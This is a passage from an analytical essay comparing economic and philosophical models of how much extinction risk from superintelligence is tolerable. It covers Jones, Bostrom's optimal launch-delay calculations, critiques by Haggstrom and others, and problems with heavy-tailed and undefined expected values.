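Decisions depend on the gap in utility between death and life today, so setting death at zero doesn't change them by itself. Jones sets this gap using evidence on how people trade money against the risk of dying, and adjusts the utility function for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption.

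*The Economics of p(doom)* gives death the same utility as life at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and makes no such adjustment. Its results are much more extreme. With growth of 30% a year after AI takes over and discounting of 3%, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. (The paper's text has 0.0028% for risk aversion of 1.5, but its table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

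| Risk aversion | Tolerable immediate risk | Value of a year of life implied by the model, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 |

The last column follows from the paper's utility function and the starting level of consumption that its results imply. If consumption is $40,000 per person, valuing a year of life at 47,000 years of consumption makes it worth almost $1.9 billion. People accept the risk of driving to work, so they don't behave as if a year of life were worth that much. If we keep the paper's growth and discount rates but value a year of life at Jones's six years of consumption, the tolerable risk for risk aversion of 2 rises from 0.001% to about 8%. The most alarming figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore result largely from where its utility scale places death, and Jones's calibration is more credible.

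Jones's figure has a weakness of its own, because it comes from choices about very small risks, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay. Someone who accepts a few hundred dollars for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying might refuse any sum for a 1-in-3 chance. Expected utility theory can explain the refusal, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make someone. But the point at which people would refuse depends on the part of the utility curve that nobody has measured.

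*The Economics of p(doom)* confirms that greater patience can raise or lower the tolerable risk. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 34% to 88%, because the benefits of faster growth accumulate forever. With risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, because consumption soon gets close to its ceiling with or without faster growth.

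Growiec and Prettner also ask how soon the planner would accept *certain* extinction in return for a period of 30% growth. At 3% discounting, the planner would accept it after 42 years with logarithmic utility and after 196 years with risk aversion of 1.5. The second figure is equivalent to the tolerable risk of 0.28%, because at 3% discounting a year 196 years from now has about 0.28% of this year's weight. Anyone who finds it absurd to trade all of humanity's later history for a few decades of wealth has reason to reject logarithmic utility, such heavy discounting, or both.

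### Extinction, individual deaths and whose choice it is

Jones's planner considers a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that agreeing with them could lower his cutoffs. One reason to consider it worse is that a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members, whereas extinction prevents every later birth.

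Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate the two kinds of risk in a model of why people are impatient. Having children can partly or fully make up for the risk of one's own death, depending on how much people care about their descendants, but not for the risk of extinction, which would kill the descendants too. They conclude that the discount rate should always include the risk of extinction, but may partly or wholly exclude the risk of individual death. The paradox in the title is that people who recognise the risk of extinction discount the future that prevention would save, so they have less incentive to prevent it.

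Jones's large cutoffs for longer lives depend on treating a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction as interchangeable. If children already compensate people for much of their own mortality, halving the death rate is worth less, and the case for risking extinction to achieve that is weaker.

Using a single planner also hides disagreements between people. Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average values it at 13 years of their own consumption and would accept less than 0.8%. Even if the two agreed on the facts and had the same utility function, a yearly risk of 2% would be attractive to the poorer person and unacceptable to the richer one, and they could not choose separately because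 extinction would kill them both.

The person who decides is also unlikely to be an average citizen. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that political leaders and heads of AI companies may have unusually low aversion to this kind of risk. Its calculations with low risk aversion are partly meant to represent a world where such people choose for everyone.

### Paying to reduce the risk

So far we have treated the risk as fixed, so society can only accept or refuse it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much of the economy should be spent on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to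 each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Whether to pay that much depends on how far the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's central case, AI brings a single 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no value to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

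Jones then varies the assumptions at random in ten million simulations, with risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If spending in the central case could eliminate only a tenth of the risk instead of half, even the first dollar would not be worth spending.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the distant future. The two-outcome model supports the same conclusion, because removing a percentage point of risk is worth (G + L)/100 whatever the current risk. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, that is 3.4 years of consumption per person, even when the risk is exactly 4.9% and the expected value of adopting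 AI is zero.

### Futures worse than extinction

Both Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)* assume that being alive is never worse than being dead. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* also lists among its dangers a world where people survive under AI rule in physical or mental suffering. If a future can be worse than nothing, extinction is no longer the worst outcome.

How bad extinction would be depends on whose lives count. Person-affecting views count only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so extinction is bad mainly because about eight billion people would die. Nobody is worse off for never having been born. Impersonal views count all possible future people equally, so the loss from extinction is the expected value of everything that would otherwise have happened, perhaps over millions of years.

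Suppose for now that extinction has a value of zero. Let V₀ be the expected value of the future without the technology, and V₁ the expected value if the technology succeeds. If both are positive and V₁ is larger, the break-even risk is 1 − V₀/V₁, which is also Jones's formula. If success adds 10 to the value of the future, the break-even risk is 1% when V₀ is 1,000, 9% when it is 100 and 50% when it is 10. At V₀ = 0 it reaches 100%, because extinction is then no worse than the expected future without the technology. If V₀ is negative and V₁ is positive, using the technology is better at any level of risk, because even certain extinction would be an improvement.

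As with the large coin flip, V₀ could be zero because futures worth +1,000 and −1,000 are equally likely. Changing the odds to 51 to 49 raises V₀ to 20, and the break-even risk for the same technology drops from 100% to 33%. The break-even risk therefore depends on how good or bad the average surviving future is.

One reason to expect a positive value is that most people want to go on living and try to make their lives better. Many more people seek happiness for its own sake than seek suffering. Most suffering is a by-product of things like poverty, disease or cheap meat, so a more capable civilisation could get what it wants without causing it. Survivors can also correct their mistakes, including mistakes about what is valuable, which extinction would make impossible.

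The opposing case is that by-products can be enormous. Humanity's growing wealth has been good for most people, but it has also led them to farm tens of billions of animals a year, many in conditions too poor for a good life. If animals count, it is much less clear that the world has been getting better. A future civilisation might create artificial minds in far larger numbers, and if they could suffer, they might have as little protection as farm animals do now. Cruel rulers and threats between hostile powers could add deliberate suffering. The ability to correct mistakes helps only if those in power want to correct them. Some moral views also give suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness, and on the strictest of these, no amount of happiness can compensate for the worst suffering.

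Neither case settles whether the expected value is positive or negative, because the two sides disagree about how to value outcomes as well as how likely they are. Two people could expect the same future, with a trillion happy lives and a billion terrible ones, and disagree about whether it was better than nothing. To resolve that, they would have to agree on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. The extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs can't establish this when the agony is someone else's.

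When the population is very large, the total also depends heavily on where we set zero, the point at which a life becomes worth living. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that an AI that maximised total welfare could end up creating as many people as possible with lives barely worth living, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". If a trillion people each have a life worth +0.1, the total is +100 billion. But if we have set zero too low by 0.2, each life is actually worth −0.1 and the total is −100 billion.

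This uncertainty doesn't justify setting V₀ at zero. The reasons for optimism concern what people want, while the reasons for pessimism concern who will exist and who will hold power, so symmetry gives us no reason to expect them to cancel. If someone counts all possible people equally and their estimates of V₀ run from well below zero to far above it, their break-even risk could be anything from almost nothing to 100%.

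## How the result depends on timing and delay

The break-even risks so far come from comparing using a technology with never using it. Bostrom also calculates how long people alive today should wait for researchers to make superintelligence safer before it is launched. In many of his cases, launching it immediately is much better than never launching it, but launching it some years later is better still.

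### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model leaves out delay. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence ends in catastrophe, the model assumes everyone dies immediately.

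Launching at a risk p therefore gives each person (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years, against 40 without superintelligence. The two are equal when

p = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The break-even risk is again G/(G + L), which is about 97% with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. At that risk, a launch leaves life expectancy unchanged at 40 years, but each person has about a 97% chance of dying at once and a 3% chance of living for many centuries.

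The break-even risk is so high because success is assumed to give people 1,400 more years. If it gave them 60 more years instead, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if each of those years were also twice as good as a year of life today.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom then adds a delay of t years before launch. Until the launch, people die at a constant hazard rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400 a year. During the delay, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In continuous time, the risk after t years is p = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the starting risk and r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

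The expected number of remaining years is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best moment, consider waiting slightly longer. For each person still alive, another year of waiting adds one year of ordinary life and rp/m₁ years from the lower risk. It costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years, because some people die who would otherwise have had a chance of the longer life. It stops being worthwhile to wait when the two sides are equal:

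1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the stopping risk, s:

s = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People should wait until the risk falls to s, which is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, and then launch. At the starting risk of 50%, waiting a year gains about 75 expected years per person and loses 17.5. At 18.6%, the gain and the loss are both about 28.5. The risk takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105, or 9.4 years, to fall that far, which agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix and the entry in his table.

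| Delay | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
| 15 years | 10% | 69% | 876 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 years |
| 40 years | 0.7% | 37% | 537 years |
| Never launch | – | – | 40 years |

Even an immediate launch at a 50% risk gives 700 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. It would still be a mistake, because waiting gives 910. A technology's risk can therefore be well below the break-even level even when waiting is better.

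Life expectancy also changes little near the best launch date. Launching after either 5 or 15 years gives a life expectancy less than 4% below the maximum, but the risk of killing everyone is 30% after 5 years and 10% after 15. Someone who cares even a little about avoiding extinction for its own sake would have a strong reason to choose the later date.

The best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little and people should launch immediately. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, and if it falls by 90% a year, only 1.7, because most of the risk is soon gone. The longest delays come from high starting risks and slow progress. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table lists a delay of 14.3 years, but one reader pointed out in a comment that his formula gives 31.4.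 With no progress (r = 0), the stopping risk is 97.1%, the same as in the choice between launching now and never launching.

In the model, a planner who repeated the calculation every year would still launch eventually, because the stopping risk stays at 18.6% while the actual risk keeps falling towards it. Another commenter had worried that the planner would keep postponing the launch, because the people alive each year would again have 40 years left. But Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay if the people in control are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades. By the planned date, a new group may have replaced them and have its own reasons to postpone.

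Under the same formula, the best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. Someone with 10 years left should want a launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier, since people who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain.

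Some people think that a life is complete after about seventy years and that further years add little. On that view, the gain from success would be much smaller and the young would have the most to lose from an early launch, so the delay should be longer. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view may be confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

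### Discounting and better lives

The calculation so far counts a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If we discount future years by 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as the baseline, instead of 35 times as good, and the now-or-never cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. Few other assumptions in Bostrom's paper change the cutoff this much.

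Discounting changes the best delay much less. In the worked case, it lowers the stopping risk from 18.6% to 15.1% and lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But if superintelligence also made each year of life twice as good, discounting would shorten the wait. This table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Life after launch is only longer | Life after launch is also twice as good |
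|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

When success only makes life longer, its benefits come after people would otherwise have died. Discounting shrinks those benefits but hardly affects the loss from dying at the launch, so a more impatient person prefers to wait longer. When success also makes life better, some of the benefits begin immediately, so a more impatient person may prefer to launch sooner. This reversal does not always occur. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 22 to 31 years, even if success makes life twice as good.

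Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is zero without discounting and 142 years at a 3% discount rate. For people alive today, waiting 142 years amounts to never launching. In the model, about 3% of them would still be alive, because it keeps the death rate constant instead of raising it with age.

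A better future after launch shortens the best delay only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting cannot exceed 34%, however good life after the launch would be. With a starting risk of 50%, even an infinitely good future would be worth postponing for 3.6 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, an infinite gain would justify any risk short of certain catastrophe. When people can wait, both options offer a chance of the same infinite gain, and waiting at first improves that chance by more than deaths and discounting reduce its value.

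Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less as their lives get longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He represents this with a risk aversion of 0.26 over total years of life, a typical value from health economics. Someone with this risk aversion would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the flip. The 0.26 is not comparable with Jones's γ, which describes the value of consumption.

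With 3% discounting and lives twice as good after the launch, this risk aversion lengthens the delay in the worked case from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. In Bostrom's table, people still launch at a risk of about 60% when the danger is great and safety improves by only 1% a year. These results are much less secure than the estimate they rely on, because researchers estimated the curve using lives of ordinary length and the results apply it to lives of many centuries.

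### A pause after the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up when researchers have a finished system to study and use in their work, and then to slow down as they run out of easy improvements.

In one of his scenarios, the system becomes available in five years, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. For the next 0.3 years it falls at a rate of 70% a year, and for one year after that at 25% a year. Progress then returns to 10% a year for five years and finally drops to 2%. If the risk is 50% today, it is about 30% when the system becomes available and 15% at the end of the two fast periods. That is the best time to launch, 1.3 years after the system first exists. (This model keeps the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the risk aversion.)

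Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. The general reason for a pause is sound, since time is worth more when research is going quickly. But the conclusion that it should last months or a few years depends on a schedule he chose for illustration.

If developers can also build the system sooner, the best plan in this scenario is to build it immediately and then study it for about four years before launching. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 11 months before the system would otherwise have existed.

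The plan is dangerous if the pause fails. Developers who build the system immediately and launch it without pausing face a 50% risk, compared with 30% if they had taken the full five years and not paused. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a four-year pause would require competitors to stop too. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ended.

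The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. In one scenario, if the system already exists and has a risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate. It rises to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine cuts the death rate to 1/1,400 without superintelligence, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also 1.5% instead of 3%. Growing danger from other causes shortens the pause. With a starting risk of 20% in the same scenario, doubling the death rate reduces the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

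One commenter objected that Bostrom tests what would happen if ordinary medicine greatly extended life, but does not estimate how likely that is. His main results leave the possibility out, which in effect gives it a probability of zero. Jones's high cutoffs for longer lives have the same weakness. In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would make the best delay longer.

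### Delay and the survival of humanity

All these results count only people alive now. Bostrom had earlier considered the impersonal view, which counts future people too. In the abstract of *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he argues that each year of delay in developing very advanced technology is an enormous loss, because a huge population could have been living happy lives across the reachable universe. But he concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

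If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while an additional percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation. Waiting ten million years to remove one percentage point of risk would therefore break even, provided nothing else destroyed the civilisation in the meantime.

That proviso turns out to matter more than the lost years. Bostrom's 2026 paper summarises a model by Binder (2021), who weighs the background risk of extinction, which accumulates while people wait, against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose the surviving future is so valuable that only the chance of reaching it counts. If humanity has a probability b of going extinct from other causes each year, waiting lowers the chance of reaching the launch at the rate b. It also raises the chance that the launch succeeds,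 at the proportional rate rp/(1 − p). The best time to launch is when these rates are equal, which gives a stopping risk of

s = b/(b + r)

This is almost the same as the formula for people alive today. The main difference is that the risk of human extinction replaces the much higher risk of individual death. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the stopping risk is 0.9% instead of 18.6%. The table compares the two policies for a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

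| | Best for people alive today | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 9.4 years | 37.7 years |
| Risk at launch | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 81% | 95% |
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 910 years | 565 years |

The impersonal view therefore favours a much longer wait, but not an unlimited one. If the background risk were 1% a year, the best delay would fall to about 17 years, at which point launching would carry a 9% risk. Two people who both care only about humanity's survival can differ by decades on the best delay because they estimate the risks of pandemics and nuclear war differently.

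Some people reject the impersonal view because it gives potential people so much weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies *Astronomical Waste* as the foundation for treating AI differently from medicine, housing or even war. A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper similarly complained that if the calculation includes more than 10²³ possible future people, the billions alive now become a rounding error.

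Another commenter tested a position in between, in which people will give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people alive today is eight months. With the 10% sacrifice, it becomes 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from almost 19% to about 6%. People alive today would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years. Every launch in that part of Bostrom's results came at least four years later. A modest concern for future people is therefore enough to change his recommendation, without treating the present generation as negligible.

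### Objections to counting expected years of life

Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch, as well as for the chance that everyone dies. A commenter pointed out that the simplest model therefore counts a technology as an improvement even if it is certain to kill 97% of people, provided the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would have had otherwise. The model gives the same score to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years.

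Most people would find the mass killing monstrous. Yet the gamble with everyone's lives seems even worse to anyone who cares about later generations, because the 3% who survived the killing could rebuild. The commenter concluded that the gamble must be unacceptable too.

Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable risk. He used it only to identify when life expectancy rises, without accounting for how fairly the years are distributed or whether additional years lose value. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers were the same. The killing would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

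These replies explain why the two cases might differ, but they do not show that the gamble is acceptable. The commenter also pointed out that Bostrom's models with delay have the same problem at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. In expected years of life, launching then is equivalent to killing 32% of the people alive, with certainty, so that the rest can live much longer. Bostrom would have to answer by appealing to values that his calculation leaves out, and those values might also change the launch date.

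One such value is the wish of people alive today for humanity to continue. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting people's well-being while mostly ignoring their other preferences. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, since grandparents want to protect their grandchildren and grandchildren want their grandparents to live long enough to benefit. Haggstrom objects that this discussion, too, includes only people alive today, so his own concern for future generations doesn't count. If someone asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

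Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences and says he would not endorse his paper's approach as a complete moral view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He also argues that voters and governments give much more weight to existing people than to people who might live millions of years from now. His critics reply that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive could lead happy lives.

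Both sides have evidence that people care about the future to some degree, but neither has a good measure of how much. The 10% test suggests that people would not have to care very much for it to change the launch date. Bostrom's omission of this concern is therefore serious for anyone who wants to use his dates as policy, although it does not make his calculations wrong for the narrower question they address.

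Haggstrom's other main objection is about consent. A patient can refuse a dangerous operation, but a person who refuses the risk of superintelligence may still die if others launch it. He thinks unanimous agreement is too much to ask, but he would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom said in response to a similar criticism that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's objection. Even if a launch would raise everyone's life expectancy, that would not by itself entitle a company or government to impose the risk on people who had refused it.

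### Why dates and risks must be averaged together

So far we have assumed that we know the starting risk and the date when the technology becomes available, but forecasts of the date are uncertain. According to Haggstrom, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive as soon as late 2026, or a few years later. In Bostrom's scenarios, the first system capable of superintelligence arrives anywhere from now to 20 years from now.

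If the technology's arrival date and its risk are connected, using the average of each gives the wrong expected value. They would be connected if, for example, a later arrival gave researchers more time to improve safety.

Return to the example with a gain of 100 and a loss of 900. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology arrives in 5 years with a 30% risk of catastrophe or in 25 years with a 5% risk. Measured at the time of arrival, the expected value is −200 in the early case and +50 in the late one. We then discount each by 3% a year and average the results:

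| | Risk | Expected value on arrival | Discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 5 years | 30% | −200 | 0.863 | −172.5 |
| Arrival in 25 years | 5% | +50 | 0.478 | +23.9 |
| Average of the two cases | | | | −74.3 |
| One case with the average date (15 years) and risk (17.5%) | 17.5% | −75 | 0.642 | −48.1 |

The correct figure is about −74, but averaging the date and the risk first gives about −48. Nearly all of the difference arises because the dangerous case is also the early one, so discounting reduces its loss only slightly while halving the value of the safer case. About 2 points come from the fact that the discount factor for the average date is not the average of the two discount factors.

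The shortcut can also err in the opposite direction. A late arrival might be more dangerous than an early one if, as Bostrom worries, hardware keeps improving during a pause. If we swap the risks, giving the technology a 5% risk in 5 years and a 30% risk in 25, the correct average is about −26. The shortcut still gives −48, because it uses only the average date and the average risk and ignores which risk goes with which date.

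Even the correct average, −74, is a poor guide if people can decide after the technology arrives. It is a reason not to commit today to using the technology whenever it appears. But if people can tell which case they are in, they should refuse the technology in the early case, where the risk is 30%, and get zero. They should use it in the late case, where the risk is 5%, and get +23.9. The average is then about +12.

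## Heavy-tailed outcomes and expected values that do not exist

In the running example, success is always worth exactly 100, but a real success could be worth anything from slightly more than the baseline to a vast amount. If the possible gains have an average, we can use it as G. But in a heavy-tailed distribution, the average may depend on outcomes so rare that nobody has ever seen one, and some distributions have no average.

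### Averages that rest on rare outcomes

The standard heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest possible outcome, and the probability of getting at least x times that minimum is 1/x^α. The exponent α controls how quickly large outcomes become rare. Doubling x cuts this probability to a quarter if α is 2, but only to a half if α is 1. The mean is α/(α − 1) times the minimum if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

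With an exponent of 1.1, the mean is 11 times the minimum, yet 93% of outcomes fall below it. The most extreme outcomes supply most of it:

| Outcomes | Share of the mean they supply |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 81% |
| Top 1% | 66% |
| Top 0.1% | 53% |
| Top one in a million | 28% |

Suppose the gain in the running example follows this distribution, with an average of 100. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the expected value is still zero. But half of all successes are now worth less than 17, and leaving out the best 1% of successes lowers the expected value to −59.

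Past results are a poor guide to an average like this. A sample of 100 independent outcomes has a 37% chance of including none from the top 1%, and its expected average is then about 3.8 times the minimum instead of 11. Even a sample of a million has a 37% chance of missing the top millionth, and its expected average is then about 7.9 times the minimum. Halving the typical error takes about 2,000 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for a bell curve. So if harms are this heavy-tailed, we can learn little about the average harm of inventions from the hundred or so major ones that Astral Codex Ten mentions, even if AI is an invention like the others.

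Heavy tails make it hard to establish that gains and losses cancel. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss, and both are Pareto-distributed with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.1. The expected value is zero. If the exponent for losses is 1.05 instead, the average loss rises from 11 to 21 and the expected value drops to −5. Yet the chance that a loss exceeds 66 rises only from 1% to 1.2%, a difference too small to detect from a hundred past cases.

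### An infinite average

In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and 2ⁿ on toss n. The prize of 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each prize adds 1 to the expected value. There is no largest prize, so the sum is infinite. Someone who maximised expected winnings would pay any price to play, although half of all games pay 2 and only one in 64 pays more than 100.

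*The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson, 2022) quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's answer that anyone who offers this game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, the first 40 prizes add 40 to the expected value and all the longer runs together add 1, for a total of 41. A bank about a thousand times as large would raise the total only to 51, so a rough guess at the limit is enough.

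A game with an infinite expected value still ranks above any finite prize. But if the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, the expected value is undefined and can't be used to rank the game.

### A sum that depends on the order

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe a variant called the Pasadena game. If the first heads comes on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ/n, but the player receives it only when n is odd and has to pay it when n is even. The results are therefore +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series

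1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

Added in this order, the series approaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. By taking gains or losses earlier, we can make the series approach any total we like:

| Order of adding | Total |
|---|---|
| Two gains, then one loss, and so on | 1.04 |
| One gain, then one loss | 0.69 |
| One gain, then two losses | 0.35 |
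| One gain, then four losses | 0 |
| One gain, then sixteen losses | −0.69 |

Every order of summation includes each outcome exactly once, with its probability unchanged. The game's expected value is undefined, and the zero in the table comes entirely from the order chosen for the sum.

Nover and Hájek reject the reply that the terms should be summed in the order of the tosses. One reason to agree with them is that a machine could hand out the same prizes with the same probabilities without tossing a coin, and the player would have no reason to value its game differently.

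The usual axioms of rational choice don't settle what the game is worth either. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that those axioms are consistent with any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff slightly improved, yet a person could obey the axioms and still prefer Pasadena. Hájek and Nover suggest in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that further axioms might settle the games' values.

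### A symmetrical distribution with no average

The Cauchy distribution looks even more like a case where good and bad must cancel. Its probability density at a value v is

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²))

The standard Cauchy distribution has a single peak at zero, and half of all outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Gains and losses of the same size are equally likely. For large v, the probability of a gain greater than v is about 1/(πv), which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. Gains up to a limit B contribute ln(1 + B²)/(2π) to the average, and this grows without limit as B rises. Losses contribute the same amount with a negative sign, so the average would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

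We can get a number by ignoring everything beyond some limits and then moving the limits outwards. With limits of −A and +A, the average is always zero. With limits of −A and +2A, it approaches ln(2)/π, or about 0.22. If the upper limit is k times as far from zero as the lower one, the average approaches ln(k)/π. It therefore approaches 1 when the upper limit is about 23 times as far from zero, and −1 when the lower limit is.

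To argue that a symmetrical distribution must average zero, we therefore have to assume that the limits extend equally in both directions, which nothing in the distribution requires. For a dangerous technology, we would have to base the limits on the largest possible gain and loss, and there is no reason to expect extinction and the best possible future to be equally far from the baseline. So even perfectly symmetrical ignorance about a technology wouldn't imply that its expected value was zero.

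Repeating the gamble doesn't help either, because the average of a million independent draws from a Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw and so doesn't settle on a long-run value. This happens even though we know all the probabilities exactly.

The problem extends to any gamble that includes such a distribution. A gamble with a 1% chance of a Cauchy draw and a 99% chance of nothing has no expected value, and the same is true if the chance of the draw is one in a trillion. Wilkinson argues that everyone faces such distributions in real life, which would make this a practical problem.

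### Whether the future has an expected value

The argument of Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the published version of his working paper, begins with three claims that many philosophers accept together:

- Impartiality: the moral value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it.
- Additivity: one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if the total value of the lives in it is at least as large.
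- Expected value theory: the best option is the one with the highest expected total value.

If every option has an undefined expected value, these claims imply that no option is better than another. They do not even imply that an option is as good as itself. Wilkinson considers this absurd, so anyone who holds all three claims needs to know whether real options have undefined expected values.

One quick argument is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with human welfare as the prize, and that even a tiny probability of this is enough to leave expected values undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument. He thinks we may know that nobody will ever play the game. It may also be reasonable to give some probability to every possible *outcome* without giving some to every possible *distribution* of outcomes.

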